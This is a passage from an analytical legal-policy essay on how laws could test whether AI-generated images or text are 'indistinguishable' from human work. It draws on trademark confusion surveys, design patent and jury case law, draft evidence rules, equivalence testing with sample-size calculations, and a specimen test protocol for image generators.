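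Even routine parts of an experiment can change how well participants recognize AI output. Researchers often begin with a few practice items and reveal the answers, so that participants understand the task. Ten practice faces with answers made up a large part of the five-minute training that raised ordinary people's recognition of AI faces from 31% to 51%. A company could include a long practice round to show that people can recognize its pictures, or leave it out to show that they can't. A statute, or the rules under it, should specify whether participants get a warning, labeled examples or feedback.

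They should also settle whether participants can consult each other or look things up. The American definition for intimate images refers to a reasonable person who views the image as a whole, which suggests that only what the image itself reveals should count. Under that reading, a panel that worked like r/RealOrAI would be unsuitable, however accurate it was. Under the European guidelines on deep fakes, the setting in which people encounter the content matters, so those guidelines less clearly rule out a quick search.

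The right observer depends on what the law is for. If it aims to protect people from fake news footage, the observer should be someone who sees the footage alone, without a warning, and the panel should include enough older people to report their results separately. If it aims to prevent insurance fraud, the observer should be a claims handler, who expects some fraud and may have had training. The same photograph of a dented car could then count as indistinguishable under the first law and distinguishable under the second, without contradiction.

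## How do courts already test what ordinary people perceive?

Courts were deciding what ordinary people would notice or believe long before AI could make pictures. American trademark cases often rely on consumer surveys. In design patent cases and criminal cases about computer-generated images, the judge or jury usually decides by looking at the designs or images.

### Trademark surveys

A company infringes a trademark if its name, logo or packaging is likely to confuse buyers about who makes or approves a product. Either side in a lawsuit can hire an expert to survey buyers. In *Eveready Vs. Squirt*, Keyes and Martin-Shakya (2025) call two survey formats the "titans" of the field.

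The Eveready format comes from a 1976 case in which the maker of Eveready batteries sued a company that sold lamps and bulbs under the name Ever-Ready. Isaacson and Botner explain that respondents see only the disputed mark, not the older mark it supposedly imitates. The interviewer asks who they think makes the product and whether that maker is connected with any other company. People who name the older brand without a prompt count as confused.

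The Squirt format comes from a 1980 dispute over the soft drinks Squirt and Quirst. Respondents encounter both brands and then say whether they come from the same company, which is why IMS Legal Strategies' *Measuring Likelihood of Confusion* (2026) also calls it a "lineup" survey. Encountering both brands can itself suggest a connection to respondents. According to The TMCA's *In-N-Out Trade Dress Dispute Part III*, several courts have suggested that experts shouldn't use the format unless shops sell or advertise the two products close together. The burger chain In-N-Out used a Squirt survey in its dispute with a restaurant called Doll N' Burger. The restaurant's expert objected that the two businesses didn't operate in the same areas, so customers were unlikely to see one soon after the other.

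Studies of whether people can tell AI output from human work must also choose between showing one item and showing two. Courts make this choice by copying the conditions in which people would actually encounter the product. Under that approach, a study of fake pictures in a news feed would show each picture by itself.

The Eveready questions also help avoid the effect of warnings, which can make people much more suspicious. JurisPro's *Designing Reliable Lanham Act Surveys*, a primer for attorneys, recommends asking open-ended questions before naming any brand. A survey on the flood picture could likewise ask "What does this show, and where do you think it comes from?" before mentioning AI. Someone who answered "a flood in that town, from a newspaper" would have taken the picture for real.

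Trademark experts also have to choose a reference observer. The National Law Review describes a survey about thevoiceofamerica.com, a site unconnected to the US government's broadcaster. The expert interviewed only adults who had visited a website for political or economic news or commentary in the past month. A sample of all adults would have included many people who would never come across the site.

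### Net confusion

Some respondents name a famous brand whatever they see, because they are guessing or because the brand dominates the market. To allow for this, the expert shows a second group a control version without the features in dispute. In the Voice of America survey, the control was the same website under a different name. The expert then subtracts one result from the other:

net confusion = confusion in the test group − confusion in the control group

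The result depends heavily on the control. The law firm Banner Witcoff gives the example of a company that sells soda in a red can with a picture of a polar bear, when Coca-Cola claims rights only in the red background. Suppose 300 people see this can and 90 (30%) say it comes from Coca-Cola. Another 300 see a green can with the same bear, and 54 (18%) say Coca-Cola, so net confusion is 12%. But the bear may remind people of Coca-Cola's advertising. If the expert used a green can without a bear and only 24 people (8%) said Coca-Cola, net confusion would be 22%.

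Both surveys would be honest, but they'd have very different effects in court. Trademark lawyers commonly treat a figure above about 25% as strong evidence of confusion and one below 10% as evidence against it. Between those figures, the result depends largely on the other evidence. In a 1976 case about a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater, 15% of respondents mentioned Beefeater liquor when asked who sponsored the restaurant. The trial judge dismissed this as a small percentage, but the appeals court disagreed. In 1983, the same appeals court held that 7.6% weighed against the maker of Miracle Whip in its dispute over the name Yogowhip.

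These percentages are low because trademark infringement depends on whether an appreciable number of buyers are likely to be confused, and 15% of a large market is a lot of people. They wouldn't work for a statute that depends on what "an ordinary person" would conclude, since a picture that fools 15% of viewers doesn't fool the ordinary viewer. They are closer to the European guidelines on deep fakes, under which fooling a minority of the audience can be enough.

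The figures are also less precise than they look. With 300 people in each group, a net result of 12% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 5% to 19%.

The version of the flood picture with purple water could serve as a control. If 60% of viewers took the original for a real photograph and 10% said the same of the purple one, that 10% would be a rough estimate of how many people carelessly accept whatever they see. Most discrimination studies instead use real photographs for comparison, which shows how often people believe authentic pictures. A good test would probably need both.

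### What standard formats do and don't fix

The two formats became standard partly because judges are wary of surveys that favor whoever paid for them. According to *Fixing Ever-ready*, courts criticize plaintiffs for methods that inflate confusion and give credit to methods that other courts have praised, so nearly all confusion surveys now follow one of the two formats. In 2017, a federal court ordered a new trial because of a flawed survey that followed neither (Uffelman, Matheson and Kilaru, 2017, *Court Says Flawed Likelihood-of-Confusion Survey...*).

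Tests of AI output have no standard format, so a company can choose the wording, the comparison items and the length of the practice round, all of which can change the result. A standard format would remove some of that freedom, even if it weren't the best design.

But standard survey formats can also preserve a mistake. Beebe and co-authors ran experiments with the leading formats and concluded that they measure whether consumers hold a belief but not how strongly. Someone who is certain that Coca-Cola makes the red can counts the same as someone who supposes it might. This matters even more for the 2003 American definition of "indistinguishable", because that definition requires a conclusion and a hesitant guess isn't one.

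Trademark law also has a test of indistinguishability. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, defines a counterfeit as a spurious mark that is "identical with, or substantially indistinguishable from," a registered one. This standard is stricter than likely confusion and carries heavier penalties. Courts compare the marks, so a shoddy handbag with a perfect copy of the logo can be a counterfeit even if anyone who handled it would know it was fake.

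A jury in a counterfeiting case can compare the suspect mark with the registered one side by side. An AI-generated picture of a flood that never happened has no original, so a court could borrow the wording of the counterfeiting test but couldn't apply it through the same comparison.

Trademark law mostly doesn't deal directly with AI works sold as a human artist's own. Geddes's *The New Art Forgers* reports that in 2023 the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 AI images in his style on sale under his name. Geddes argues that artists in this position have no remedy, largely because the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that claims of false origin can be brought by the producers of physical goods, not by the creators of the works in them. Even if buyers are thoroughly confused about who made such a picture, a survey showing this can't help an artist who has no claim to bring.

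### The ordinary observer

Design patents protect how a product looks. The test for infringement dates from *Gorham v. White*, an 1871 Supreme Court case about the handles of spoons and forks. The lower court had compared the designs as someone in the trade would. The Supreme Court rejected this because an expert can always find some difference between two designs, so nobody would ever infringe. It asked instead whether the resemblance would deceive an ordinary observer "giving such attention as a purchaser usually gives" into buying one design thinking it was the other.

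Whether people recognize an AI picture depends on whether they glance at it or study it for 20 seconds, but most laws on AI output don't specify how much attention to assume. *Gorham* sets the standard at the attention buyers normally give. A deep-fake law could similarly refer to the attention people usually give to a post or a phone call. The reason for excluding experts also applies, since a forensic analyst can find flaws that ordinary viewers miss.

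In 2008 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, revised the ordinary observer test in *Egyptian Goddess v. Swisa*. The patented design was a hollow nail buffer with a square cross-section and abrasive pads on three of its four sides, while Swisa's had pads on all four. The court held that the ordinary observer compares two designs in light of earlier ones, so small differences matter more when many earlier designs are similar. It decided that no reasonable jury could find infringement, and the case ended without a trial.

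An equivalent rule for AI images would assume a viewer who has already seen many of them. This could change the result, because such a viewer might recognize a glossy finish as a sign of AI when someone else would not. The legal standard would also shift as people became more familiar with AI, even if the statute stayed the same.

Neither case required a survey. The parties can offer one, but a judge or jury usually just compares the designs. This is cheap, and reasonable enough when both objects are in the room and the question is how alike they look. But nobody measures whether the judge or jury sees what ordinary buyers see. In *Gorham*, much of the evidence that buyers would be deceived came from people in the silverware trade, who gave their opinion of what other people would notice.

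### Juries and computer-generated images

Criminal courts have relied on jurors for a harder task, judging by eye whether an image shows a real child. After the Supreme Court's 2002 ruling on images made without a real child, defendants began to argue that prosecutors must either identify the child in a picture or call an expert to testify that the child was real. The appeals courts refused to require this generally. The best-known statement comes from the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Randy C. Kimler* (2003): "Juries are still capable of distinguishing between real and virtual images".

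In Kimler, the Tenth Circuit cited no experiment on whether jurors can tell real images from virtual ones. It relied on a remark by the Supreme Court that if virtual images were identical to illegal ones, they would drive the illegal ones from the market, since few producers would risk prosecution by abusing real children. That argument is about producers' incentives and doesn't show what jurors can see. The case was also a poor test of the issue. Kimler hadn't raised the argument at trial, so the judges looked only for an obvious error, and his lawyers had left all 69 exhibits out of the record on appeal.

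Judge Lynch (2007), in *United States of America v. David Rodriguez-Pacheco*, wrote for the First Circuit that every federal appeals court to consider the question had refused to require experts, and cited decisions from five of them that accepted jurors' ability to tell. The Seventh Circuit also refused in 2009, and later cited that decision to support letting jurors judge a child's age without an expert.

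In the First Circuit's case, the defendant's sentence depended on whether he had at least ten images of real children. An FBI expert testified about nine, but the prosecutor, apparently through an oversight, never asked him about the tenth. The trial judge applied the expert's criteria himself, looking at the skin, muscle tone and position of the hands, and concluded that the child was real. Judge Torruella dissented, arguing that digital imaging had advanced so far that a judge wasn't qualified to decide this alone.

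Lynch replied that the articles the dissent relied on described altered photographs of real people, not invented people who looked real. One law review note said that ordinary people generally can't tell real images from computer-generated ones, but it cited only a sales brochure for graphics hardware, which contained no such claim. Lynch also noted that known images kept appearing in these cases, including some from magazines of the 1970s and 1980s, before realistic computer graphics existed.

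This last argument relies on base rates. If nearly all such images show real children, a juror who always answers "real" will nearly always be right. It was a good argument in 2007, but it weakens as AI-made images become more common.

In *United States v. Frabizio* (2006), the trial judge thought that ordinary jurors couldn't reasonably be expected to tell real images from computer-generated ones, and added that even a photographic expert couldn't settle the question by looking.

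### Experiments with the jury in mind

In *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits* (2016), Holmes, Banks and the computer scientist Hany Farid tested how well people can tell computer-generated portraits from photographs because, they said, courts typically rely on jurors to assess where an image came from. A 2003 law let prosecutors charge people over virtual images of child sexual abuse as obscenity, but Holmes and colleagues say that juries were reluctant to send someone to jail when no child had been harmed, so it still mattered whether an image was real or virtual.

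Researchers matched each of 30 computer-generated portraits, mostly made in 2014 or later, with a photograph of someone of similar age, gender, race and pose. They equalized brightness, contrast and color across the images. Each of 250 online participants judged all 60 faces and had to wait at least three seconds before answering. Participants correctly identified 92% of the photographs but only 60% of the computer-generated faces. Average d′, a measure of how well participants could tell the two apart, was 1.64, down from 2.46 in an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo with images made before 2010.

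The two experiments used different pictures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The tendency to answer "photograph" appeared in both, and it matters more in court than average accuracy because jurors in these prosecutions can wrongly convict someone if they mistake a computer-generated image for a photograph. Participants made this mistake with 40% of the computer-generated faces and the opposite mistake with only 8% of the photographs.

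Labeled examples reduced this tendency. Before the test, another 250 people saw ten computer-generated faces and ten photographs, each correctly labeled. Their d′ was only slightly higher, at 1.73, but their accuracy was around 80% on both kinds of picture. The training mainly changed how much evidence people needed before they answered "photograph". A court could show jurors similar examples, though the two sides would almost certainly argue about which examples to use.

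Holmes and colleagues thought real jurors might do better than this. Their participants had no incentive to be accurate and usually answered within five seconds, and a face seen from the neck up offers fewer clues than a whole body in a room. *Identifying Computer-Generated Portraits* (Mader, Banks and Farid, 2017), a follow-up study of training and incentives, still described people as fairly good at the task.

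The Tenth Circuit's claim was defensible in 2003, although jurors were never as reliable as it implied, but it is much harder to defend now. People reached a d′ of only about 0.33 with unselected images from two of the generators that Tan and colleagues tested, a fifth of the 2016 figure. One experiment used portraits and the other used images of things like receipts and dented cars, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

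### Have courts reconsidered?

Courts don't yet formally test what ordinary people perceive. The judges and lawyers who draft the federal rules of evidence have spent three years on AI. Their chair, Judge Jesse Furman, reported in May 2026 that an amendment on deepfakes wasn't warranted for now (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Few courts had faced the problem. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only fifteen judges said they had dealt with deepfake issues. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that the survey covered 931 judges.

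That figure can include only judges who knew there was an issue. A fake good enough to fool both the judge and the other side wouldn't appear in the survey.

The committee has nevertheless drafted a rule to keep in reserve. At present, a party that offers a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic, and the jury then decides whether it is. Under draft Rule 901(c), if the opponent presents enough evidence that generative AI fabricated the item, the party offering it must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. One reason given in the draft's explanatory note is that deepfakes "have become more difficult to detect by jurors". The note adds that even a witness who knows the subject may believe a fake.

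The law professor Rebecca Delfino argues that witness testimony and metadata may no longer be enough to expose AI manipulation (Delfino (2025)). She wants judges, not juries, to decide authenticity, because studies are beginning to show that jurors can't detect deepfakes, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. But Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, expect judges as well as juries to struggle with such evidence.

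There is little reason to think judges are better than jurors at spotting fake recordings. The draft rule helps because it makes the parties produce evidence of where a recording came from, which a judge can weigh even if the judge can't perceive anything wrong with the recording.

LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Even if the draft became law, it would cover only whether a jury sees an item, and it wouldn't directly change the rule in *Kimler*, which lets a jury convict on the pictures without an expert.

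### When jurors believe that AI made it

Jurors' beliefs about whether a person or AI made a work can also affect how they decide other questions. In *AI Artists on the Stand*, a UC Irvine Law Review article, Avery and Schuster had 397 Americans read about a company that wanted advertising images in a painter's style. Half read that the company had hired a freelance designer, and half that it had used an AI image generator. Both groups then compared the painter's work with the same allegedly copied pictures and answered questions on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

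| Statement | Told human-made | Told AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| The two works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| I would sue if I were the artist | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |
| Using the image was a fair business practice | 2.91 | 2.05 |

The average infringement rating crossed the scale's midpoint. The instructions had told participants that copyright doesn't protect style and that they should consider only the artistic expression in the original painting. A second experiment a few months later, with a small business in place of a large company, found a similar gap (1.95 versus 2.77), though both averages were below the midpoint.

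Avery and Schuster's results suggest that this bias lies mostly in judgment, although they call it perceptual. They also asked, without the legal wording, how much the new picture resembled the original. Those answers differed much less (3.81 against 4.10), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The large gaps were in answers about fairness, ethics and effort. People seem to have seen roughly the same resemblance but been more willing to call it "substantial" when they disapproved of how the company had made the picture. The participants answered alone online in 2023, so deliberation or greater familiarity with AI might weaken the effect.

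Although the researchers told participants the supposed origin, and so didn't measure how well jurors can work it out, the experiment suggests a problem for perceptual triggers. In a prosecution for a forged intimate image, jurors will usually hear that the image is a forgery before they consider whether a reasonable person could distinguish it from an authentic one. They can't then view it as someone who doesn't know would. Some may notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, while others may call the forgery convincing because they want to punish the person who published it. An Eveready-style survey avoids both problems because its respondents can judge the image without knowing that it is forged or what depends on their answer.

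## How could "indistinguishable" be written as a test with a pass mark?

Broadcasting engineers already have a pass mark for "indistinguishable". Sound on its way to a radio or television audience goes through several rounds of compression, and each round can damage it. ITU's *User requirements for audio coding systems for digital broadcasting* (2019), a standard from the International Telecommunication Union, requires sound that has gone through eight rounds to be "subjectively indistinguishable from the source" for most types of program. Listeners sit in a set position and compare the compressed sound with the original in a blind test. They rate any damage on a five-point scale, where 5 means that they can't hear any. Average scores must generally be above 4.5, and the worst item must not score below 4. (The union approved a newer edition of *User requirements for audio coding systems for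 digital broadcasting* (2025) in May 2025.)

On this scale, a 4 means listeners can hear a difference but don't find it annoying. The standard therefore tolerates a few audible differences. The 2003 American definition does much the same with the word "virtually", but the standard states its tolerance as a number.

ISO/IEC (2015) set a similar standard for compressed images, using a forced-choice procedure to measure whether an observer can distinguish a compressed image from the original. In one version, the screen alternates rapidly between the two, so any difference shows up as flicker. Participants must pick the image that doesn't flicker, and their choices determine whether the compressed image is classified as visually lossless or lossy, according to *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025). *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment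 for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) points out that the flicker makes observers more sensitive to differences than they would normally be.

Such strict conditions suit engineers who want nobody to notice the compression. They would be wrong for a law against deception, because a fake that people could detect only in a flicker test would fool almost everyone.

### Seven choices

A legislature that wanted a pass mark for AI output would have to make at least seven choices:

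| Choice | What the rule must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whether the test covers one item, one system or AI in general | One version of one company's image generator |
| Comparison items | Which human or authentic items people see | Recent photographs of similar scenes |
| Observer | Whose perception counts | Adults in the same age proportions as the population |
| Task | What people have to do | See one picture at a time and say whether it is a real photograph |
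| Viewing conditions | Device, time limit, warnings, practice and outside help | On a phone, for up to ten seconds, with no practice |
| Measure | Which number decides the result | Accuracy, d′ or the share fooled |
| Threshold | How high or low the number must be, and how certain | At least 50% fooled, with 95% confidence |

These choices depend on whom the law is meant to protect. For chatbots, it matters whether that person is chatting or only reading. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) describes a "displaced" Turing test, in which people read the transcript of an interrogation that someone else conducted. This is a weaker test of the machine because readers can't ask their own questions. But it may resemble a more common situation, since many online exchanges are also read by people who aren't part of them. A rule for help-desk chatbots should require testing with people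 who chat with them, while a rule for bots that argue in public comment threads should also require testing with readers.

### Two pass marks, opposite verdicts

The most literal pass mark for "indistinguishable" is accuracy within five points of chance, which means 45–55% if half the items are AI-made. Another option is a minimum share fooled, such as 50%. The two can disagree about the same output, as three results from earlier experiments show:

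| AI images | Accuracy | Share fooled | Within five points of chance? | At least 50% fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image, tested by Tan and colleagues | 56% | 52% | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in Conjointly's 2025 survey | 51% | 48% | Yes | No |
| Invented ChatGPT faces, tested by Kramer and colleagues | 43% | 80% | No | Yes |

(These verdicts use the averages and ignore margins of error.)

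People accepted the ChatGPT faces as real more often than they accepted real photographs, yet the faces fail the accuracy test because people's accuracy fell below its lower limit. GPT-4.5 would fail for the same reason, since interrogators were right about it only 27% of the time when it played a character. A legislature could fix this by dropping the lower limit and requiring only that accuracy be no higher than 55%.

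That wouldn't change the result for Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Viewers could tell its images from photographs slightly better than the rule allows, but they still took about half of the images for real. The share of images taken for real is the better measure for a law against deception, while an accuracy limit is closer to the Korean phrase "difficult to distinguish".

But the share fooled also falls when people become more suspicious of everything, which could end the duty. Suppose a scandal leads viewers to judge 60% of AI images and 60% of photographs to be AI-made. Only 40% of the AI images would fool them, so under a 50% threshold the images would no longer need a label, even though viewers can't tell them from photographs at all.

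A ratio would avoid this. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes a well-known precedent from drug regulation, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the ratio between their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25, after allowing for error. A law on AI images could borrow the lower figure and apply whenever people accept AI images at least 80% as often as photographs. All three sets of images in the table would meet this test, though Gemini-3-Pro-Image would only narrowly pass. A legislature would still have to justify the 80% figure, since it comes from a different field.

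### Why "no better than chance" isn't enough

It would be a mistake for a legal test to count output as indistinguishable unless people do significantly better than guessing. Such a test would be easy to base on existing findings. Of the 30 studies that Ramos reviewed, 17, with 2,285 participants in total, reported no confidence that people could detect AI content better than chance.

Suppose a study collects 80 independent judgments and half of them are correct. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 61%, so the result is consistent with guessing, but also with people being right 60% of the time. If their true accuracy were 60%, more than half of studies this size would fail to distinguish it from guessing. As Tomek and colleagues explain, a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one.

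Very large studies have the opposite problem, because their results can be statistically significant even when the effect is far too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a paper on what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen. The Microsoft quiz produced about 287,000 judgments. If they had all been independent, an accuracy of 50.2% would have been significantly better than guessing.

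Under such a rule, the verdict would depend on the size of the study as well as on how well people can tell the difference. A company could test its images on a few dozen people if it wanted them to count as indistinguishable, or on a hundred thousand if it wanted the opposite verdict.

### Testing for equivalence

*Equivalence testing* avoids this problem by checking whether any difference is small enough to ignore. The tester first sets an *equivalence margin*, the largest departure from chance that will still count as "cannot tell". With a margin of five percentage points, the tester runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true accuracy of 55% or more and the other to rule out 45% or less. If both succeed, the tester can conclude that accuracy is within the margin.

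Each test normally allows a 5% risk of error. The procedure is then the same as calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies between 45% and 55%. There are four possible kinds of result:

| 90% interval for accuracy | Better than chance? | Within five points of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 48–53% | Not shown | Yes |
| 51–54% | Yes | Yes |
| 47–59% | Not shown | Not shown |
| 57–63% | Yes | No |

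An interval of 51–54% means that people can tell the items apart slightly better than chance, but the difference is within this margin. An interval of 47–59% is inconclusive, so a statute has to specify what happens then. If a company must label its output unless it proves that people can tell it from human work, an inconclusive study leaves that duty in place and gives the company a reason to pay for a larger study. If a regulator must first prove that people can't tell, the same study leaves the company with no duty to label.

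*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) reports an equivalence test on an AI system that imitates how beginners write computer programs, including their mistakes. Across 852 judgments, 71 participants trying to tell records of its work from those of real students were right 52.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues set the equivalence margin at a d′ of ±0.3 and concluded that accuracy was equivalent to chance (p = 0.038).

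For someone with no bias, a d′ of 0.3 means an accuracy of about 56%. Assuming the judgments were independent, the 90% interval for accuracy is 50.0% to 55.6%, so the same data would have failed with a margin of five points. The conclusion also applies only to records that the researchers had adapted by breaking the system's large code changes into smaller steps to resemble the recordings of students.

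The margin can determine whether the test is passed, so Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting it before collecting data. It should reflect the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing the margin, and that it depends partly on the consequences of acting on the result.

A margin of five points may be too strict for a law against deception. Viewers who are right 60% of the time and favor neither answer would still take 40 of every 100 AI images for real. Few legislators would consider that harmless just because viewers who guessed would mistake 50. A margin of ten points would treat those images as indistinguishable and would also make the test much cheaper.

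*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin that its data could support, a method that would keep the tester from choosing the margin. For an accuracy above 50%, this margin is the number of points above 50% added to 1.645 standard errors. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, it would be 2.8 + 2.8, or 5.6 points. A laboratory could report that figure, and legislators or a regulator could decide whether it was close enough.

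### How many judgments?

For a margin of five points, a 5% risk of error in each one-sided test, and an 80% chance of passing if people are truly guessing, the calculation is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860 independent judgments

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of error. The 1.282 comes from the 80% chance of passing, with the 20% chance of failure split equally between the two tests. The 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer when people are guessing, and the 0.05 is the margin. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number:

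| Margin | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 215 |
| 5 points | about 860 |
| 3 points | about 2,380 |
| 2 points | about 5,350 |

These figures assume that true accuracy is exactly 50%. If it is 52%, it is only three points below the upper limit, and the five-point test needs about 1,700 independent judgments.

In practice, judgments aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. Suppose each person makes 40 judgments, and the correlation between any two of a person's judgments is 0.05. The tester must then multiply the number of judgments needed by 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95. That raises the total from 860 judgments to about 2,530, which requires 64 people.

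The test needs even more judgments when some pictures are harder to judge than others. If accuracy varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test with 100 AI images and 100 photographs would need roughly 4,000 judgments from about 100 people. With 75 pictures or fewer in total, no number of people would be enough, because chance differences in which pictures were chosen would alone account for all the permitted error. Conjointly's 2025 survey had 12 pictures, so it couldn't have passed this test however many people took part.

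### A specimen test for an image generator

Suppose a law requires visible labels on the output of any generator whose images adults can't tell from photographs. A test could work like this:

1. The tester records the generator's exact version and uses the settings that the public gets by default.
2. For a random set, the tester draws 100 requests at random from a large collection of users' requests for realistic pictures, and keeps the first image that the generator makes for each.
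3. For a picked set, a skilled user works from the same 100 requests and earns a bonus for every viewer fooled. This user can reword the requests, make up to a dozen images for each, edit them with ordinary software and submit the most convincing.
4. For each request, the tester finds a recent photograph of a similar scene, confirms who took it and when, and saves all the pictures in the same size and format.
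5. A sample of 200 adults, in the same age proportions as the population, takes part. Half of them judge the random set and half judge the picked set.
6. Each person sees 20 AI images and 20 photographs in a mock news feed on a phone, for up to ten seconds each. They answer "real photograph", "AI" or "can't tell", with no practice and no feedback.
7. The tester calculates a 90% interval for accuracy that allows for differences between both people and pictures. The generator counts as indistinguishable if the upper end is no higher than 55%.

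A "can't tell" answer earns half a point for accuracy, the average for a guess, and doesn't count as being fooled. The tester also publishes the share fooled and the share of photographs that people accepted, so anyone can apply a different pass mark. If the law protects older people in particular, the tester needs about 200 more participants over 65, because the main sample has too few for a separate verdict.

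This design leaves out the lower limit of 45% because images that people accept as real more readily than photographs should need a label too. If people's true accuracy were 50%, a generator would count as indistinguishable about 90% of the time. At 52%, that would fall to a little over half the time, so a regulator who wanted a more reliable result would need more pictures and more people.

Suppose accuracy is 63% for the random set (interval 60–66%) and 52% for the picked set (interval 49.2–54.8%). Then the generator's ordinary output is distinguishable, but a determined user can make it indistinguishable. The law would have to specify which result counts. A law against deception should use the picked set, which is closer to what a forger would publish. The result for the random set would still indicate how many harmless, unconvincing pictures would also carry labels.

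The verdict should expire as soon as the company changes the model or its default image processing. A verdict on one model is a poor guide to its successor. If recognition falls by about five points a year, as the comparison by Das suggests, a year-old verdict could be wrong by the whole margin. Even without such changes, the verdict should expire after about a year, because users share better prompts, viewers learn new clues and phone cameras change. A finding that people can tell the difference may need to expire sooner, since the company would have no reason to check whether it was out of date.

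### One picture in a court case

A court deciding about one picture can use a simpler test, because variation between pictures doesn't matter. Each participant can judge the picture only once, which avoids correlation between answers from the same person and makes it possible to test people without a warning.

Suppose 400 people see the flood picture in the news feed where it appeared and say what they think it shows. If 230 of them (57.5%) take it for a photograph of a real flood, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 62%. That would be good evidence that an ordinary person would conclude the flood was real, if "an ordinary person" means more than half of people.

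A pass mark of accuracy within five points of chance would make little sense here. The only picture is a fake, so someone who calls everything fake is always right, and the percentage of correct answers partly measures how suspicious people are. Showing other groups a real flood photograph and the purple-water version would help correct for this.

A generator's certificate wouldn't settle the case in either direction, since one picture can be much better or worse than the generator's usual output.

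The parties should run the survey as early as they can. If they wait for a trial two years after publication, people may have learned to recognize flaws that nobody noticed at first, and the survey would understate how many people the picture originally fooled.

Surveys can't be used in some of the most serious cases. Showing a forged intimate image to 400 strangers would repeat the harm that the TAKE IT DOWN Act is meant to prevent, and showing participants sexual images of children would be a crime. In those cases, the judge or jury would have to look at the image and decide for themselves, perhaps with evidence from experiments on less harmful pictures.

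### A test without viewers

Mukherjee and Chang's alternative is a statistical test for groups of works that needs no human observers. They developed it for intellectual property law, where they consider it untenable to keep relying on an ordinary observer's impression.

After an AI model has turned each picture into a list of numbers, the test gives every pair of pictures a similarity score, from 1 for identical lists down towards 0 for very different ones. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) combines the averages:

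MMD² = average similarity of human–human pairs + average similarity of AI–AI pairs − 2 × average similarity of human–AI pairs

If the two groups come from the same process, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. For example, if they are all 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If human pairs average 0.6, AI pairs 0.7 and mixed pairs only 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.5.

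To rule out luck, Mukherjee and Chang shuffled the pictures between the groups 500 times and required a p-value below 0.01, so the real grouping had to give a larger gap than nearly all the shuffled ones.

In the art collection where people were about 58% accurate, the test separated human art from AI art in all ten styles, from Impressionism to Japanese prints. It found no difference in any of 30 checks where both groups came from the same source. To detect the difference between human and AI art at least 95% of the time, it needed six or seven pictures per group for Stable Diffusion's images and six to ten for an older model's. In a separate check on text, it needed 7 to 15 patent abstracts per group to tell technical fields apart.

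Mukherjee and Chang call the contrast with the 58% figure a "perceptual paradox", but part of it comes from comparing a verdict on a group with verdicts on single pictures. Suppose a person is right about each picture 58% of the time, makes independent mistakes, and knows that all the pictures in a set come from one source. The majority of their answers would be right about 69% of the time for a set of nine pictures, and about 95% of the time for a set of 101. The statistical test is still far more efficient than this.

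The statistical test may show AI art becoming easier to distinguish from human art even as people get worse at recognizing it. Mukherjee and Chang studied five models released between December 2021 and July 2025 and found that the measured gap between AI and human art more than doubled, from 0.078 to 0.169. The newer images had fewer visible flaws but, as a group, were further from human art. For imitations of Monet's water lilies, the gap rose from 0.181 to 0.501. People's ability to recognize AI images probably declined over the same period.

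The test can also respond to differences unrelated to who made a picture. It separated human paintings from copies to which Mukherjee and Chang had added heavy digital noise, but not from copies with ordinary levels of noise. A representation designed to match human judgments of similarity reduced the measured gap between human and AI art, but the test still found a significant difference in every style. With enough pictures, the test could probably separate almost any two sources, so a law that used it would need to set a minimum gap as well as a p-value. Mukherjee and Chang leave choosing these thresholds to future research. Failing to find a difference between two groups of five pictures also wouldn't prove that both groups came from the same process.

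A copyright dispute about whether a generator merely reproduces its training data may reasonably replace human observers with a more sensitive instrument. Mukherjee and Chang support this by pointing to art competitions whose judges gave prizes to AI images without realizing it. But a perceptual statute is meant to address exactly those mistakes. Suppose a company showed that its fake news photographs differed statistically from real ones as a group, with a p-value of 0.002. If the law accepted this as proof that the pictures were distinguishable, the company could publish them without labels even if every reader believed they were real.

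## What goes wrong when a duty depends on perception, and would another trigger do better?

The main argument for a perceptual trigger is that it applies where AI output is likely to deceive people and exempts most other output. A cartoonist who uses AI to draw the mayor as a frog doesn't have to label the picture, nor does a carmaker who uses it to show a car driving across the clouds in an advertisement. If these pictures had to carry the same label as a fake news photograph, readers would see so many labels that they would probably stop noticing them.

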